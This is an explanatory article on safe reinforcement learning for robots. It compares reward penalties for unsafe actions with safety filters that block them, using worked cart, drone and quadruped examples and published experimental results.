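# Penalising unsafe actions or blocking them when robots learn by reinforcement

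## How a robot learns by trial and error, and where safety can enter

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries an action, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers have used it to fly small drones and to get humanoid robots to climb stairs. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note in their 2022 survey of the field, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that an ordinary learner explores at random and repeats undesirable actions many times before it learns good ones. Such actions are harmless in a video game, but on a robot a single one can break a joint or injure a bystander.

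Designers can make the robot safer in two main ways. They can subtract reward whenever it does something dangerous, so that it learns to avoid such actions, or they can place a check between the learned program and the motors to replace dangerous commands before they take effect. They can also do both. The choice affects the number of accidents and also what the robot experiences during training, which is what it learns from.

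### Learning from reward

Training proceeds in short time steps. At each step, the robot's sensors measure the state, meaning the condition of the robot and its surroundings. A learned rule called the policy uses these observations to propose an action. The world then moves to a new state, and a formula written by the designer turns the outcome into a reward.

For example, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, had a simulated quadrotor fly a figure of eight in five seconds, choosing an action fifty times a second. The state held twelve numbers: position, velocity, tilt and the rate of change of tilt, each along three axes. The action set the thrust of the four rotors. The reward at each step was exp(−2e²), where e is the drone's distance in metres from its target position, so the drone earned 1 when exactly on course and about 0.14 when one metre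 off.

The return is the sum of these rewards over a whole run, and a perfect flight in this experiment would have scored 250. In training, most algorithms discount rewards that lie further off:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away (two seconds, for this drone) counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return, so a robot may accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. That loss can be a safety penalty, because the algorithm treats penalties as negative rewards.

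The return isn't known until the run is over, and a good run can contain bad actions. Many algorithms therefore train a second program, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which training narrows the gap between the critic's estimate and the return the robot actually obtains, while the policy shifts in the direction the critic's feedback indicates. If the critic rates two actions exactly alike, its feedback doesn't shift the policy towards either.

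Algorithms also differ in which experience they can use. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is popular in robotics, learns from data that the current version of the policy has just collected. An off-policy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), stores past experience in a replay buffer and can keep learning from steps that older versions of the policy took. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this reuse reduces the number of interactions needed with the environment. On a physical robot, every interaction takes time and causes wear. The distinction matters for safety because each record contains an action. When a safety check changes an action, the record could contain either the proposed action or the executed action, which is the one that reached the robot.

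### Unsafe before anything has gone wrong

A cart near a wall, for example, might have a strong motor that brings it to any commanded speed almost at once, but weak brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s each second. It then needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second.

Suppose the cart is 0.2 m from the wall and rolling towards it at 1.0 m/s. It needs 0.5 m to stop, so no command can prevent a collision. The cart is therefore in an unsafe state, even though it has not touched anything yet. If it were standing still at the same spot, its state would be safe, because it could stay there. The command "go at 1.0 m/s" would still be an unsafe action, because it would take the cart from a safe state to an unsafe one.

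A real machine can make an accident unavoidable before it happens, so a reward formula that reacts only to accidents registers the mistake late. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods for keeping robots safe, gives the example of a drone that has hit nothing but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses a car whose steering is wrong for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road but may already be certain to leave it.

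The safe set consists of the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. For the cart, it contains every combination of distance and speed v in which v²/2 is smaller than the distance left. From any state in the safe set, at least one action keeps the robot in the set, and any action that does so is safe. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) require every possible outcome of a safe action to lie in the safe set, however improbable.

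Usage of "safe set" varies a little. Hsu, Hu and Fisac call the full collection the "maximal" safe set, and use "safe set" for any failure-free region in which the robot can keep itself indefinitely. Small safe sets are easy to find. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that never moves will never hit anything, though Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not satisfy customers.

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to failure. A permissive filter changes an action only when it would take the robot out of the safe set. Engineers can seldom build one exactly, because the computation is infeasible for most robots of practical interest. Working filters use a smaller region instead, so they reject some harmless actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a safety check, which may reject a safe action but must never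 pass an unsafe one.

### The cart and its speed limit

A simple filter for the cart limits its speed towards the wall, in metres per second, to twice its distance from the wall in metres. At distance d = 0.2 m, the limit is 0.4 m/s. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a rule of this form in *CBF-RL* to train a humanoid robot to walk around obstacles, capping its speed towards an obstacle at a constant times the remaining distance.

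The policy proposes 1.0 m/s, but the filter executes 0.4 m/s, so after 0.1 s the cart is 0.16 m from the wall. The correction, which is the difference between the proposed and executed actions, is 0.6 m/s.

At 0.16 m from the wall, the limit has fallen to 0.32 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.0 m/s again, the filter executes 0.32 m/s and the cart ends the step at 0.128 m. Every step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so the cart creeps towards the wall without ever reaching it. Slowing from 0.4 to 0.32 m/s in a tenth of a second takes a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², which is within the brakes' limit of 1 m/s².

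The rule is stricter than it has to be. A cart that holds speed v for one step and then brakes fully covers 0.1v + v²/2 metres, which stays within 0.2 m at any speed up to about 0.54 m/s. A permissive filter would allow a proposed speed of 0.5 m/s, whereas this one cuts it to 0.4 m/s. The margin is useful if the brakes are weaker than the designer believed, but it also means that a proposal the filter corrects may have been safe.

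In workplace safety, a near miss is an unplanned event that could have caused injury, illness or damage but did not. The University of Utah's *A near miss* takes this definition from a fact sheet by OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, and the National Safety Council. In robot learning, the term covers two rather different events.

There are two kinds of near-miss. In a blocked proposal, the policy proposes an unsafe action and the filter stops it. The cart's proposal of 1.0 m/s was one of these, and it left the cart 0.16 m from the wall, moving slowly and in no danger. In a close call, the robot physically comes near to failure without failing. If the cart has no filter, drives at 0.5 m/s for one step and then brakes as hard as it can, it stops 2.5 cm from the wall. Every action in that run is safe by the definition above, but the run records what the last few centimetres are like,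 which the blocked proposal does not.

If a robot's designers measure only whether it has failed, the algorithm learns about danger only from failures. Hsu and colleagues contrast this failure signal with a graded one, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which changes at every step and lets the algorithm learn from near-failures too.

### What a designer can choose

Penalties come in two forms. A violation penalty, C, is subtracted from the reward when the robot breaks a safety constraint. A correction penalty is subtracted when the filter changes an action, and it is often proportional to the squared correction, with a weight w that the designer sets. According to Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, the correction penalty has two advantages: it applies before the robot has broken any constraint, and the size of the correction measures how unsafe the proposed action was. In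 the cart's first step, C does not apply because the cart broke no constraint, but a correction penalty would be based on the full 0.6 m/s correction.

A violation penalty is rarely triggered in training with a reliable filter, because the filter prevents the violations. Designers who combine the two measures therefore mostly attach the penalty to the filter's corrections. They can also compute what the filter would have done and subtract reward for the difference, but let the robot carry out its original proposal. The cart then drives at 1.0 m/s, hits the wall, and also loses reward for the proposal. This amounts to penalty-only training, although it needs a working filter to compute the penalty.

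During training, a designer can use a penalty, a filter, both, or neither. When the trained robot is deployed, the filter can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Yang, Werner and colleagues tested six of them on a simulated navigation task, and Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig covered the other two in their drone experiments.

| During training | Deployed without a filter | Deployed with a filter |
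|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | Yang and colleagues; Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues |
| Penalty only | Yang and colleagues; Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues |
| Filter only | Yang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues; Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues |
| Both | Yang and colleagues; Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Yang and colleagues; Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues |

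Experiments with the same label in the table can differ considerably in the feedback they gave the robot. In the navigation task, the ordinary reward already deducts 1 for hitting an obstacle or a wall, so "neither" means no filter and no additional safety term. "Penalty only" in that study means a graded deduction for proposed actions that break the speed rule, while in the drone study's main comparison it means a fixed deduction for each violation.

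Some of the cells describe common engineering practice. For example, engineers often add a filter only at deployment, because they typically design the controller without one in mind. Other cells are mainly diagnostic. Hardly anyone recommends training with a filter alone and then removing it, but testing that combination shows what the policy does when nothing corrects it.

Recent papers make different choices about filters and penalties. *FAITH* (2026) trains through a filter and adds no safety term to the task reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) deploys each policy with the same filter it had in training. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) filters actions and also subtracts from the reward the distance between the proposed and filtered actions, which would be 0.6 for the cart's first step. Researchers who use both a filter and a penalty in training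 disagree about whether to keep the filter afterwards. Yang and colleagues use both so that the robot can later run without a filter, whereas Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping it.

The benefit of a filter during training also depends on where the robot trains. A simulated robot can crash without damaging anything, so a filter is worth using in simulation only if it helps the robot learn better or faster. On a physical robot, the filter also protects the machine and the people near it while the policy is still bad.

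These choices lead to three positions. Some designers would penalise unsafe actions through the reward and let the robot learn from the penalties, which requires no model of how the robot moves. Others would block unsafe actions during training, keep the same filter at deployment, and use the reward only to describe the task. A third group would both block and penalise unsafe actions, so that the robot is protected while it learns to propose actions that need no correction.

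Penalising unsafe actions and blocking them differ on four questions. The first is what a robot learns from a blocked action. If a filter reduces proposed speeds of 0.8 and 1.0 m/s to 0.4 m/s, both proposals produce identical outcomes, as *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The second is whether a robot that never fails finds out what is dangerous. The third is how the robot behaves when the filter makes a mistake or someone removes it. The fourth is whether a penalty teaches the robot to avoid danger or only to avoid whatever triggers the penalty.

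## The case for penalising unsafe actions in the reward

Designers who use penalties want the policy itself to be safe. If training succeeds, the policy proposes only safe actions, so nothing else on the robot has to check them. The designer also doesn't need to know much about the danger in advance. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, point out that engineers often know which states count as accidents, such as a robot striking itself or a car driving on the wrong side of the road, but seldom know which earlier states make the accident unavoidable. A penalty requires only a way to detect the accident, and the critic then learns which actions tend to lead to it.

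Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, note that filters with a safety guarantee typically depend on a verified safe region, which becomes much harder to compute as the number of state variables grows. A filter also takes computing time at every step, and Thomas and colleagues warn that planning ahead on the robot may be too slow for real-time control. The argument about speed is now somewhat weaker, because the filter that Yun and colleagues built for a simulated drone needs 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, and the four-legged robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* run their filter on board fifty times a second.

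Penalties also let a robot take a small risk for a large enough gain, which the strict filter of Oh and colleagues never allows. A designer can set a penalty of 5 for a scraped bumper and 5,000 for a broken leg, and the algorithm will weigh each penalty against the reward for the task.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between a shortcut and a longer, safe route. The shortcut returns 10 but the robot crashes in 1% of runs, and the safe route returns 8. If each crash incurs a penalty C, the shortcut returns 10 − 0.01C on average, which is more than 8 when C is below 200. With a penalty of 100, ten times the shortcut's return before penalties, the robot would still take the shortcut.

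Even a large enough penalty has no effect until the robot has crashed. The chance of no crash in the first 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A critic trained on 100 runs without a crash would value the shortcut at 10, whatever the size of C. The robot needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of at least one crash. If the shortcut caused a crash only once in a thousand runs, C would have to exceed 2,000, and the robot would need about 3,000 runs for the same chance of a crash.

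For any finite crash penalty C, the shortcut is worthwhile if the crash rate is low enough. Taking it is the right behaviour if C reflects the harm a crash does. If the designer wants no crashes at all, no finite penalty can guarantee that when outcomes are random.

The published guarantees mostly assume that an action in a given state always has the same outcome. Under this assumption, Thomas and colleagues derive a lower bound on the penalty. They suppose that a robot outside the safe set fails within H steps, and that the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max. At best, a robot that takes an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and then pays the penalty. At worst, a robot that stays safe earns r_min for ever. The safe action is always worth more if

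C > [(r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max] / (1 − γ)

Here C is deducted once, when the robot fails, and the robot receives no reward after that. Thomas and colleagues spread the same amount over all later steps, so their C equals this one multiplied by 1 − γ.

The cart from the previous section has a top speed of 1 m/s, and each time step lasts a tenth of a second. Once a collision is unavoidable, the cart hits the wall within one second even under full braking, so H is 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 10.6. The penalty can be this small because the cart can collect at most ten more rewards before it crashes. A machine that takes up to 500 steps to fail would need a penalty of about 15,000, because discounting greatly reduces the weight of a penalty that far in the future.

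Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that if outcomes are certain and the time to failure has an upper limit, some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe, and any larger penalty leaves that policy equally good at the task. One of their examples is a robot on a shelf, which loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end but gains 1 per second while falling off the edge. With a discount time of one second, their formula requires a penalty of about 4.4 for a one-second fall and about 295 for a five-second fall. They advise designers to penalise the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, which in this example is leaving the shelf rather than hitting the floor.

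The task reward also affects the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If they reward it only for resting at its target height, any positive penalty is enough. If they instead reward it for being near that height at any speed, it can earn reward even at speeds from which it can no longer recover. The penalty then has to be at least 111, although the reward never exceeds 1 per step.

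These proofs apply to the best possible policy, which a neural network only approximates. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still suffices for a network. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, but it doesn't work as written because one formula divides by a quantity that their assumptions make negative. The shortcut example suggests that a bound for random outcomes is hard to find because two actions can differ so little in risk that no fixed penalty reliably separates them.

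Exploration raises the threshold further. Algorithms such as SAC keep the robot's actions partly random, and the designer sets how random with a number called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a higher temperature calls for a larger penalty, because a random action may make the robot fail. However, simulated pendulums trained at higher temperatures also settled further from the failure region and withstood stronger disturbances.

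### Ending the run at a violation

Many designers end the training run when the robot breaks a constraint, instead of choosing a penalty size. Oh and colleagues explain that this works as an implicit penalty, because the robot loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. For a robot that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, the rest of the run is worth up to 100, so ending it has the same effect as a deduction of up to 100.

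The size of this penalty depends on the task reward, and it can have the wrong sign. If the robot loses 1 at every step until it reaches a distant goal, crashing early ends the losses and can leave it with a higher total reward. Some standard simulated walking tasks avoid this problem by giving a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from their experiments so that the task reward would not already contain a safety term.

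*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a severe failure of this method. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal among pillars, and in preliminary runs each collision ended the episode. Without the paper's proposed extra safety term, the policy deteriorated until it collided in 100% of runs. The reward included a penalty for every step, which may have favoured ending episodes early. In the final experiments, the arm could pass through the pillars but received a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one.

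### A budget for violations

A designer may find it easier to state how many violations are tolerable than to put a price on each. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a standard framework for this, the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The robot has to maximise its expected return while keeping its expected total cost within a budget d:

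J_c = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

The common way to train under such a budget is to subtract the cost from the reward with a weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust λ as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

The step size α sets how fast λ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for violations, which rises while the robot is over budget and can fall once it is under. It says the method requires only small changes to PPO or SAC code.

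Suppose the delivery robot's designer tolerates a crash in 0.5% of runs, so d is 0.005, and sets α to 1,000. Ignoring discounting, the robot starts on the shortcut with a cost of 0.01, so each update raises λ by 5. After forty updates λ reaches 200, without the designer having to work out that number. But if each update uses 100 runs, the robot crashes about forty times in the process.

Once λ passes 200, the robot switches to the safe route. Its cost drops to zero, λ falls by 5 at the next update, and the robot soon prefers the shortcut again. The best policy within the budget would take the shortcut in half of all runs, chosen at random, and earn an average return of 9. No value of λ makes the robot prefer this mixture, because below 200 it always takes the shortcut, above 200 it never does, and at exactly 200 every mixture scores the same. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example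 to make the general point, and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

Neural networks change more gradually than this robot, but they show similar swings. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognised challenge, even for methods with a single multiplier. One remedy, borrowed from industrial control, adjusts λ according to the current constraint violation and how quickly it is changing, as well as the accumulated total. Another adds a quadratic penalty to the objective.

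Achiam and colleagues instead compute a new multiplier at every update. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), first collects runs with the current policy and estimates how small changes to that policy would affect return and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated return among those that keep the estimated cost within d and the new action probabilities close to the old ones, within a limit δ. If no change meets both conditions, CPO changes the policy only to reduce the cost.

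The estimates are reliable only near the current policy, so the limit δ also restricts how far the robot can overspend:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

In this bound, ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε. The guarantee is loose, because even an ε of 0.01 would allow the cost to exceed its limit by 14, while a robot that stayed in an unsafe state for ever would accumulate only 100.

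In the experiments, CPO kept costs much closer to the limit than the ordinary multiplier method did. One task rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but confined it to a smaller region. CPO held the cost near the limit, but under the multiplier method the cost spiked after the robot learned to run, about 350 updates into training. Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties. With a weight of 1, the robot incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

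### Accidents during training

A robot that learns from penalties has to break the rules to learn them. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, an early comparison of penalties with a safety filter. They simulated a ball and a spaceship, each in two settings, and ended the run whenever the object crossed a boundary. The penalised learner lost reward when the object was inside a strip along the boundary, and they tried six strip widths. The filter used a simple model of how each action changes the distance to the boundary, which they fitted beforehand to 1,000 runs of random actions per task.

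Violations occurred at every strip width, and no single width was best on all the tasks. The filtered learner committed no violations during training and learned faster. On the spaceship tasks, where only reaching the target earned a reward, it was the only learner to find a useful policy.

The comparison by Dalal and colleagues is weaker evidence against penalties than it looks, because they never tested whether a larger penalty would have worked. They varied the width of the strip but kept the penalty on the scale of the task reward, at 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship. Crossing the boundary also ended the run, so an object losing reward in the strip could stop its losses by crashing.

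The usual reply to the objection is to train in simulation. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, robots trained in 8,192 simulated games at once, in which an attacker tries to reach a line and a defender tries to stop it. On real robots facing a human, the policy trained with a violation penalty completed 3 of 10 trials without a violation as attacker and 5 of 10 as defender. The policy trained by ending runs at a violation completed 6 and 8. In simulation against other policies, each had avoided violations in about 69% of games. The human used strategies that the robots had not met in training, so the penalised policy's drop may not be due to inaccuracies in the simulator.

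Another reply is to let most of the robot's accidents happen in a model that it learns as it trains. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues fits this model to the robot's experience and uses it to predict ten steps ahead from states the robot has visited. It recomputes the penalty from their lower bound in every round. On four simulated tasks, it earned similar or higher returns than methods without a model, with a fraction of the violations. Some violations remained, and a larger penalty reduced them further but slowed learning. The algorithm also needs a model of how the robot moves, though only during training, so it loses one attraction of penalties.

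Accidents become rarer as a penalised policy improves. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car with SAC, ending each run at a violation, and the running total of violations levelled off as the policy learned to avoid most of them. However, a robot that rarely meets a danger may later forget to avoid it.

### Rare disasters within the budget

A budget on expected cost limits the average, so it can allow an occasional catastrophe. If the delivery robot exactly meets its 0.5% limit, it will still crash about fifty times in 10,000 runs. *Turning Safety into Competence* adds that the average depends on the opponents a robot meets. A policy that stays within its budget against training opponents may exceed it against new ones.

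Some researchers respond by limiting a measure of risk instead of the average cost. Conditional value at risk, for example, is the mean cost over the worst few per cent of runs. *TRC* (2023) uses this measure in an algorithm that, like CPO, limits how far the policy can move in one update. The measure helps when accidents vary in severity, because it gives more weight to the worst ones, but it adds little if every crash counts the same. If a designer allows an average of 0.1 crashes per run over the worst 5% of runs, the robot can still crash in 0.5% of all runs, which is the budget the delivery robot already had.

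Setting the budget to zero is a stricter reply, and it also removes the problem of mixtures because the robot no longer has any permitted risk to allocate. Massiani and colleagues show that the problem then becomes an ordinary task inside the safe set, and that a large enough penalty can solve it if outcomes are certain. With a Lagrange multiplier and d = 0, the cost can never be under budget, so λ can rise but never fall. One early run of accidents can therefore leave the robot permanently overcautious. A designer also cannot confirm a zero crash rate by testing, because a robot that crashes in 1% of runs still has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a crash.

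### Whether adaptive methods solve the problem of size

Critics also object that results depend too heavily on C. In theory a penalty can be too small but never too large. In training, however, a very large one can discourage exploration or make the calculations unstable, as Massiani and colleagues acknowledge. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) tested several fixed weights on a task in which the learner had to minimise control effort. A weight of 1.05 succeeded, but 105 did not.

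Supporters of adaptive multipliers reply that the algorithm can find the right weight itself. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) argues that a fixed weight usually can't enforce a statistical requirement, so the weight has to change during training. Recent tests on simulated robots support this reply less than one might expect.

Yun and colleagues trained a wheeled vehicle to follow a winding path and a drone to fly a vertical loop. Both paths left the permitted area by design, so the robot had to give up some accuracy to stay safe. The researchers ran training ten times with each method and tested each resulting policy 1,000 times. The table gives the share of test runs without a violation and the typical distance from the path (for the vehicle, the sideways distance).

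| Training method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: distance from path | Drone: safe runs | Drone: distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fixed penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

The high fixed penalty was far safer than either adaptive method. In its worst violation, the drone rose 4 mm above its ceiling. The penalty did make the robots cautious, since Yun and colleagues' filtered policy stayed about twice as close to both paths and was safe in every run. But the drone still flew more accurately with the high penalty than with either adaptive method.

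The quadruped game in *Turning Safety into Competence* gave a similar result. When both simulated robots had the same task, the policy trained with a fixed penalty avoided violations in 75.9% of games, compared with 69.1% for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and 65.3% for CPO. Ending runs at a violation did better than all three, at 84.2%. Both sets of results come from researchers who were proposing filters and had less reason to perfect the alternatives, although the quadruped team tried extra settings for the two adaptive methods.

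CPO fared worst on the real quadruped. It committed a violation in all ten trials as attacker. It committed none as defender, but it kept out of the human's way and lost every game.

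## The case for blocking unsafe actions and keeping the block

Designers who favour blocking treat safety and the task as separate problems. They build a filter that keeps the robot safe whatever action the policy proposes, train the policy with the filter on, and deploy the two together. The reward describes only the task, so the designers don't have to weigh a broken leg against a faster run.

In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) compare the filter to a driver-assistance system that can overrule a student driver. They argue that keeping a machine safe is generally easier than controlling it well. Oh and colleagues point out that engineers can compute the filter once and use it for any number of tasks, because it depends only on how the robot moves and what counts as a failure. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) reports tests of one filter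 on a four-legged robot with several combinations of route planner and walking controller.

### Deriving the cart's speed limit

A control barrier function, h, is a number computed from the robot's state. It is zero or more inside a safe region and negative outside. In its simplest form, the rule that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the region, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero and may not fall at all, so the robot cannot cross. Some earlier versions of the rule never let h fall anywhere, which was stricter than necessary.

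For the cart, let h be its distance d from the wall. Driving towards the wall at speed v reduces d at the rate v, so the rule becomes −v ≥ −αd, or

v ≤ αd

With α = 2 per second, this is the speed limit from the first section, which allows 0.4 m/s at a distance of 0.2 m. The filter then executes the permitted action closest to the proposed one. For the cart, this is the smaller of the proposed speed and 2d. For a robot with many joints, a computer finds the closest action by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. Yang and colleagues prove that the rule still works when a computer applies it in short steps, apart from an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter.

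The rule is too strict at 0.2 m from the wall, but it is too lenient further away because its derivation assumes that the cart adopts any commanded speed at once. The cart's brakes are too weak for that. At 0.55 m from the wall the rule allows 1.1 m/s, so it does not slow a cart travelling at its top speed of 1.0 m/s. One step later the cart is 0.45 m from the wall and needs 0.5 m to stop. Even under full braking, it will hit the wall at about 0.3 m/s.

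Lowering α to 1 would solve this, because following the limit requires a deceleration of α times the current speed, which would then never exceed 1 m/s². It would also halve the permitted speed at 0.2 m. Ames and colleagues describe a better solution, which builds the barrier from an emergency manoeuvre. The designer picks a manoeuvre, such as full braking, and sets h to the smallest distance from the wall that the cart would reach while carrying it out:

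h = d − v²/2

The region where h is at least zero is now the cart's entire safe set, because nothing stops the cart sooner than full braking. For most robots nobody knows the best emergency manoeuvre, and a worse one gives a smaller region.

### Searching and simulating ahead

A predictive filter needs no formula for the whole safe region. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's version, the filter searches at every step for a plan of N future actions. The first action should be as close as possible to the one the learner proposed, every predicted state must respect the constraints, and the plan must end in a region the designer already knows to be safe, such as standing still. The robot executes only the first action and stores the rest. If the search fails at the next step, the robot follows the stored plan.

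Suppose the cart is standing 0.2 m from the wall and its plan must end with the cart stopped. With a seven-step plan, the cart can move at full allowed speed for one step and use up to six to brake, so the filter allows 0.54 m/s, the same as a permissive filter. With a three-step plan, the cart has only two steps to brake, so the filter allows just 0.2 m/s. A longer plan makes the filter less cautious but takes more computing.

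The filter also needs a model to predict with. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for an uncertain model by tightening the constraints for steps further ahead in the plan, and their guarantee then holds with a probability the designer chooses. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that, in practice, a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the robot's state and a fallback if the optimisation fails.

Other filters replace the search with a single fallback manoeuvre. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three of them. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the policy followed by the fallback. If the simulated run stays safe and ends in a known safe region, the robot follows the policy for that step. Otherwise it starts the fallback. Gatekeeper simulates switching to the fallback at several times, and lets the policy continue if any of them works. A backup control barrier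 function uses the fallback only to define a safe region, then picks the permitted action closest to the policy's, as the cart's filter does.

### Learning which states are safe

A safety value function V gives the smallest safety margin that the robot can be sure of keeping from its current state onwards. The designer supplies g, the current margin, which might be the distance to the nearest obstacle and is negative after a failure. V then satisfies

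V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over z of V(s′) }

Here s is the state, a is the robot's action, z is the worst disturbance the robot might meet (such as a shove), and s′ is the next state. The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero. For the undisturbed cart, V is d − v²/2, the same as the barrier built from full braking.

Computers can solve this equation on a grid of states, but only for up to about six variables, according to Oh and colleagues. For larger robots, researchers estimate V with reinforcement learning. One network is trained to keep the robot safe, another is trained to apply disturbances that make it fail, and a critic estimates V from their interaction.

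A filter can leave the policy alone until an action would make V negative, and then hand control to the learned safety policy. This filter is permissive if V is exact. A filter can also limit how quickly V falls, as a barrier function does, so that it intervenes earlier but more gently.

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a filter that switches to the safety policy at the last moment with one that intervenes gradually, using a simulated four-legged robot under adversarial pushes of up to 50 newtons. In 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 16% of the time without a filter, 38% with the switch and 100% with the gradual filter. A learned V contains errors, and a filter that waits until the last moment leaves no margin for them. The switch also caused chattering between the walking policy and the safety policy, so the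 robot made little progress. This result complicates the usual advice to choose the most permissive filter available, which assumes that the boundary of the safe set is known exactly.

### Why a perfect filter need not reduce performance

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues prove that a robot trained with a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as any policy that never takes an unsafe action. Many researchers have assumed that a filter limits how well a robot can eventually perform.

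Let A_safe(s) be the set of safe actions in state s. A perfect filter φ turns each proposal a into an executed action φ(s, a), and has two properties:

φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposal a

φ(s, a) = a for every a in A_safe(s)

The second property makes the filter permissive. During training, the filter is simply part of the environment. If the robot proposes a, it receives the reward and the next state that φ(s, a) produces. Let J_filtered(s) be the highest expected return from state s in this environment, and J_safe(s) the highest return of any policy that takes only safe actions. The theorem states that

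J_filtered(s) = J_safe(s) for every s in the safe set

It also covers nearly optimal policies. If a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment, running the policy through the same filter gives a safe policy whose return is within ε of the best safe return.

The proof compares the options at a single step. A robot in the filtered environment chooses

max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[J(s′)] }

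where r is the reward and E[J(s′)] is the expected return from the next state. A robot restricted to safe actions chooses

max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[J(s′)] }

The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, so the filtered robot has exactly the same options as the restricted robot. The two maxima are therefore equal for any J. Because γ is below 1, repeating either calculation leads to a single solution for J, which must be the same for both. A policy's return in the filtered environment is the return from the actions the robot executes, so the result also holds in deployment.

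When the cart is at 0.2 m, a permissive filter converts proposed speeds of 0 to 1.0 m/s into executed speeds of 0 to 0.54 m/s. This is the full range of safe speeds, so the filter removes no speed that a safe policy could have used.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and stays the same throughout training and deployment. The safe set must contain at least one state, and every run has to start inside it. The environment and the reward formula must not change over time, and rewards must be bounded.

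The condition on the safe set is strict because it covers even the most improbable outcomes. If a gust of wind could have any strength, a drone would have no safe states. Engineers therefore set a limit on the disturbances they design for, and the guarantee holds only within that limit.

The theorem also doesn't compare the robot with policies that take risks, as the delivery robot does on its shortcut.

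Oh and colleagues prove that training in the filtered environment is safe, and that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges there. Convergence depends on the usual conditions, including enough exploration after filtering. They leave the speed of learning to future research, so the theorem doesn't show whether a filtered robot learns faster or slower than an unfiltered one.

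If the filter is too strict but never changes an action it permits, the same proof applies with a smaller set of actions, and the robot can learn the best policy the filter allows. For example, if the filter limits the cart to 0.4 m/s and the best safe speed is 0.5 m/s, no amount of training will get the cart to 0.5 m/s. If the filter lets unsafe actions through, the safety guarantee fails.

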